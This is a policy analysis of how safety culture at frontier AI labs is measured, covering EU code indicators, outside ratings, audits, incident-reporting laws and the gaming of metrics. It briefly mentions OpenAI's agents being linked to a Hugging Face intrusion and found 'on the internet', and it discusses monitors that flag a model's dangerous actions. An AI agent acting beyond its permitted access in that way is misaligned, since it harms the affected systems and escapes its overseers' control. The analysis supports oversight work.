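The whistleblowing notice is the only indicator that consists of paperwork, but a lab could produce a plausible document for nearly all the others, so an assessor who accepts documents will learn little about how the lab behaves.

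The survey indicator combines three things that need different questions. Staff can report whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, but they are poor judges of whether they understand the framework. A lab should test their understanding with a factual question, such as which evaluation result would delay a launch. The indicator also sets no pass mark. A lab could claim to meet it if 55% of staff were comfortable raising concerns, or if it surveyed only its managers.

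The indicator on retaliation covers only people who inform "competent authorities", so its wording would exclude an employee whose lab punished them for talking to an outside tester such as METR.

The seven indicators are only examples, which weakens them further. For Measure 8.1, on who is responsible for risk, the code presumes that a signatory complies if it does everything on a list, which includes not letting the executive who monitors risk also run research or product development. Measure 8.3, which lists the seven indicators, has no such presumption. A signatory can argue that it promotes a healthy culture without meeting a given indicator, and a signatory that meets all seven has no guarantee that the regulator will find it compliant.

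The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Most of the 21 probably don't build models advanced enough for Measure 8.3 to apply, since the experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety and security chapter would bind only five to 15 companies.

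The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying obligations in August 2026. It is too early to judge how enforcement affects culture, because only four months have passed, less than one cycle of the yearly notice to workers. Missing documents will be easier to penalize than a poor culture, because a regulator can prove that a notice never went out but would struggle to prove that staff were too uncomfortable to raise concerns. Signatories must also keep track of their key decisions about risk and show them to the EU's AI Office on request, but they may compile this material after the request arrives. The office should therefore ask for dated originals, such as the survey report that the board received at the time.

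### What outside ratings measure

The most prominent outside rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to June 3 and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic came first with a C+.

One of the 37 indicators covers reporting culture. A company following best practice would have at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear", and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. For this indicator, the index lists lawsuits, dismissals, leaks and public statements as evidence, but no such survey for any of the nine companies.

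The 70% benchmark is also too low. BP's Texas City site, where the explosion happened, would have met it, because employees there in hazard-related jobs scored 72% on a similar question in the Baker Panel's survey.

The same indicator treats a low number of leaks as a good sign, on the theory that the company is resolving problems internally. A company whose staff are afraid would also have few leaks. Reviewers disagreed about how to judge DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, which had no publicly reported cases of retaliation. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture.

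The index also scores whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria. Only OpenAI earned points for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days, a promise it could keep by sending a form letter. All nine companies scored zero both for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, for example by tracking appeals, anonymous reports and retaliation, and for checking whether people suffer retaliation in the year after an investigation. A company gets no points where the institute found no information, so some may do these things privately.

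A second rating, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored only the text of companies' safety frameworks as of 2025. Its culture score is the average of three criteria. xAI's score is an example of how the researchers converted that text into numbers.

| Criterion | Text credited in xAI's framework | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models", and warnings about misuse and loss of control | 50% |
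| Risk culture | A possible survey of employees about future developments in AI | 50% |
| Speak-up culture | Whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies | 75% |
| Average | | 58% |

If the survey sentence had been missing and the risk culture score had fallen to 10%, the average would have been 45%. One sentence about a survey that xAI might run could have added 13 points. That would have raised xAI's overall score by only about a third of a point, because culture makes up a tenth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. But anyone who quotes the culture score alone is relying heavily on that sentence.

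The two ratings rank the companies very differently.

| Company | Culture score in the framework study | Whistleblowing policy in the index (out of 10) | Governance grade in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 63% | 5.7 | B |
| xAI | 58% | 1.0 | F |
| OpenAI | 20% | 5.4 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 5.6 | C− |
| Meta | 3% | 4.7 | D+ |

Much of the difference comes from the choice of evidence. The index counted OpenAI's separate published policy on raising concerns, but the framework study did not. Google's policy isn't public, so its 5.6 rating relies largely on Google's own answers to the institute's survey. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former employee. The ratings are also several months apart.

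The framework study acknowledges this limitation. It took companies' promises at face value, and it cites as an example xAI's release of Grok 4 without the documentation xAI had promised in its framework. The scores are useful for comparing promises, and readers can check each judgment against the full quotations. The scores should not be used to rank cultures, because a company can quickly raise its score by rewriting a paragraph, while changing how managers treat bad news takes much longer.

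### Culture evidence in audits and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes letting auditors look beyond the documents by giving them access to staff interviews and governance records, with more access when the audit is meant to provide more confidence. It defines four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and a broader view of the company. The top two aren't yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

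In a safety culture audit, an auditor at the lowest level could confirm that a lab ran a survey and reported its results correctly, while one with more access could interview the people who skipped the survey.

The proposal would combine occasional deep assessments of things that change slowly, including safety culture, with extra reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Culture may change faster at a lab that replaces much of its staff within three years, so departures and reorganizations should also trigger a review. If a lab disbands its risk team in April, a favorable culture assessment from March should lapse. This fits the proposal's principle of withdrawing an audit's conclusions when their main assumptions no longer hold.

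Culture evidence could also support a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Safety cases for AI usually argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would contain it, or that it is unlikely to attempt harm. An argument about safeguards often depends on people. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of dangerous actions, and drills show that staff stop 60% of flagged actions in time. Together they stop only 57% of dangerous actions. A safety case that cites only the monitor's 95% assumes that staff stop every flagged action in time, so the lab should include the drill results. These results are more defensible than an overall culture score because they support one specific claim, which another drill could refute.

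### Reporting and audit laws

Laws on AI incidents depend on a lab's culture more than they regulate it. Under the EU code, a signatory has two days to report a serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, counted from when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. A lab whose staff are slow to pass on warnings therefore gets more time than one whose staff escalate them at once. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion a week after the intrusion ended, so the five days would have started only then, even if the rule had covered an unreleased model.

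These duties mostly exclude near misses. A company has to report patterns of near misses only if they seem connected to a serious incident, and it can leave them out of the initial report. When OpenAI first saw agents on the internet in May, it probably would not have had to report it then. A regulator needs these cases to judge a lab's culture, because they show what staff do before anyone is hurt.

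In the United States, California's SB 53 gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 has whistleblower protections similar to California's. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

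Whether those audits cover culture will depend partly on the standard auditors use. If they check only whether a company followed its own framework, a company can avoid scrutiny of its culture by promising nothing about it. California creates a similar problem because it can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A lab takes a legal risk if it promises to delay a launch when fewer than 80% of staff feel able to object, but it can avoid that risk by saying only that it "may consider staff views." The law should therefore require some minimum evidence about culture, such as a yearly survey by an outside firm, so that cautious lawyers cannot leave it out.

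Reuters reported that six companies have also agreed, under a voluntary accord with the White House, to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due in January. An auditor can test many controls without learning anything about culture. For example, an auditor can confirm that two people signed a launch approval, but would need an interview to find out whether the second person felt free to refuse.

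### How other industries improved their figures

A 1999 study in *Ergonomics* by Glenn Pransky and colleagues compared official injury reports with workers' own accounts at three industrial sites. Fewer than 5% of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year. In a questionnaire, over 85% described work-related symptoms, and 30% had lost time or needed restricted duties because of them. The 30% is the fairer comparison because not every symptom is a reportable injury, but even by that measure most of the serious cases were missing from the official reports. Managers wanted to reach a target of no reported injuries, and the researchers concluded that safety incentives had indirectly discouraged reporting. They could not say how much of the gap the incentives caused because they had no comparable sites without incentives.

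In a 2008 study of 38 construction contractors, Tahira Probst and colleagues compared each company's injury log with medical claims from the same project. Contractors with a poor safety climate had left 81% of eligible injuries out of their logs, compared with 47% at contractors with a good one. If a contractor of each kind had 100 eligible injuries, the one with the poor climate would log 19 and the one with the good climate 53. Judging by the logs alone, the contractor with the poor climate would seem nearly three times as safe.

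An accurate safety record can also mislead. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without an injury that kept a worker off the job when it exploded on April 20, 2010, killing 11 people. Executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on its record. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its injury statistics, and paid executives part of their safety bonuses, which the executives donated after a public outcry. The record may have been accurate, but it had the same flaw as Texas City's injury rate, and in this case it also affected pay.

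Surveys are just as vulnerable to gaming. British universities compete in league tables that use the National Student Survey, in which final-year students rate their courses. In 2008 a recording emerged of staff at Kingston University urging psychology students to give high ratings, because employers would think less of their degrees if the department ranked badly. The body that funded English universities removed the department from that year's results. One recording cannot show how common such coaching is, but the same argument would work equally well at an AI lab, where employees who criticize the lab in a published survey risk devaluing their own shares.

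Coaching can raise a survey average without persuading many people. If 30 of 90 respondents answer 7 instead of 6, the average rises by a third of a point. A plant's average in the nuclear survey could move about that much by chance, so nobody could detect the coaching from the average alone.

### What happens to a count of internal reports

Suppose an AI lab's models behave unexpectedly 200 times a year, and its staff notice half of these incidents. At first, only the safety team sees how many incidents staff report. Then the lab publishes the number, and newspapers rank labs by it. Finally, the lab ties managers' bonuses to it. The figures below are invented, but each change in them follows from people's incentives.

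| | Private | Published | Bonus for fewer reports | Bonus for more reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprises | 200 | 200 | 240 | 200 |
| Surprises that staff notice | 100 | 100 | 120 | 100 |
| Noticed surprises that staff report | 60 | 45 | 18 | 70 |
| Trivial reports | 20 | 10 | 2 | 330 |
| Total reports | 80 | 55 | 20 | 400 |

Once a lab publishes its count of surprises, the count can fall without anyone lying. Managers ask people to settle small matters in conversation instead of reporting them, and the lab narrows its definition of a surprise. The published figure improves by 31% although the models behave as before.

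A bonus for fewer reports does more damage. Staff know that a report could cost their manager money, so they report only what they cannot hide. The lab also stops learning from surprises, and more of them happen. Its reported count is three-quarters lower than when the count was private, but its actual record is 20% worse.

Rewarding more reports also fails, because staff add trivial reports and the safety team may not have time to read them all. Suppose staff report 70 real surprises and file another 330 trivial reports to meet the target. If the team can read only 200 of the 400 reports and picks them at random, it will see about 35 of the real surprises. When the count was private, staff reported 60 real surprises and the team saw all of them.

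Publishing report counts doesn't always discourage reporting. NASA publishes its totals and still gets plenty of reports from aviation staff. But each total covers a whole industry, so a rise doesn't make any one airline look bad, and reporting can spare people a penalty. An AI lab's count covers only that lab, so a rise can make it look bad, and reporting doesn't spare its staff a penalty.

The EU code makes gaming harder to avoid because one of its indicators concerns incentives. A lab would do better to respond by ending bonuses tied to launch dates for the people who assess risk. That would remove a financial reason to approve a dangerous launch without creating a number to manipulate. Paying managers for low incident counts would be a mistake, because it would reward them for underreporting incidents.

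### Remedies and the public's claim to know

An auditor can deter a lab from leaving incidents out of its records by finding incidents independently and checking whether each one appears there. The auditor must find them in the raw logs, because a sample from the lab's own incident list would contain none of the missing ones. If the lab has omitted 10% of its incidents, checking 30 gives a 96% chance of catching at least one omission. If the lab has omitted only 2%, the chance falls to 45%, so this check is better at exposing systematic concealment than an occasional lapse.

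Using several measures together also helps, if gaming one makes another look worse. If managers discourage reports, fewer are filed, but a search of the logs finds more unreported surprises. If they answer concerns with form letters, response times improve, but more people appeal. The lab should show these figures side by side instead of combining them into one score.

Changing the survey questions each year stops managers from preparing staff for particular ones. A lab could keep ten questions permanently and draw another ten each year from a bank of 40, though only the permanent ten would show a trend. Changing the questions would not prevent the kind of coaching recorded at Kingston, where staff asked for high ratings in general. A better defense is for an outside firm to choose the survey date without warning managers and to ask, "Has anyone suggested how you should answer?"

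Confidential reporting removes much of the temptation to game the figures. The lab gives its full figures to a regulator or auditor, who publishes only a conclusion. The oil industry divides its four tiers of indicators in a similar way. The public must then trust whoever sees the data, and regulators can fail, as the NRC did when it overlooked known warnings at Davis-Besse. Some companies will also claim confidentiality mainly to hide embarrassing figures.

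The public has a strong claim to know more about how well a lab handles danger, since people outside the lab bear most of the risk and cannot avoid it by choosing another company's product. But publishing a number does not help them if publishing it makes it a worse measure. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that companies publish summaries and give full reports to their boards, and sometimes to regulators. For culture, the summary should contain enough detail for outsiders to notice if the lab weakens its methods.

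| Who receives it | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | Serious incidents, the survey's core questions and response rate, the auditor's name and conclusion, and any limits the auditor faced |
| The regulator and auditor | Counts of reports and near misses, survey results by department, response times and the outcomes of retaliation complaints |
| The outside survey firm only | Individual answers and comments |

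The decision whether to publish is hardest for the lab-wide results of the core questions. Publishing them gives a lab a reason to coach staff on their answers, but withholding them lets it hide a collapse in trust. A reasonable compromise is to publish them a year late and let the auditor publish sooner if they fall sharply. The delay would weaken the link between the results and the current quarter's share price or launch, and executives would still know that the results will come out.
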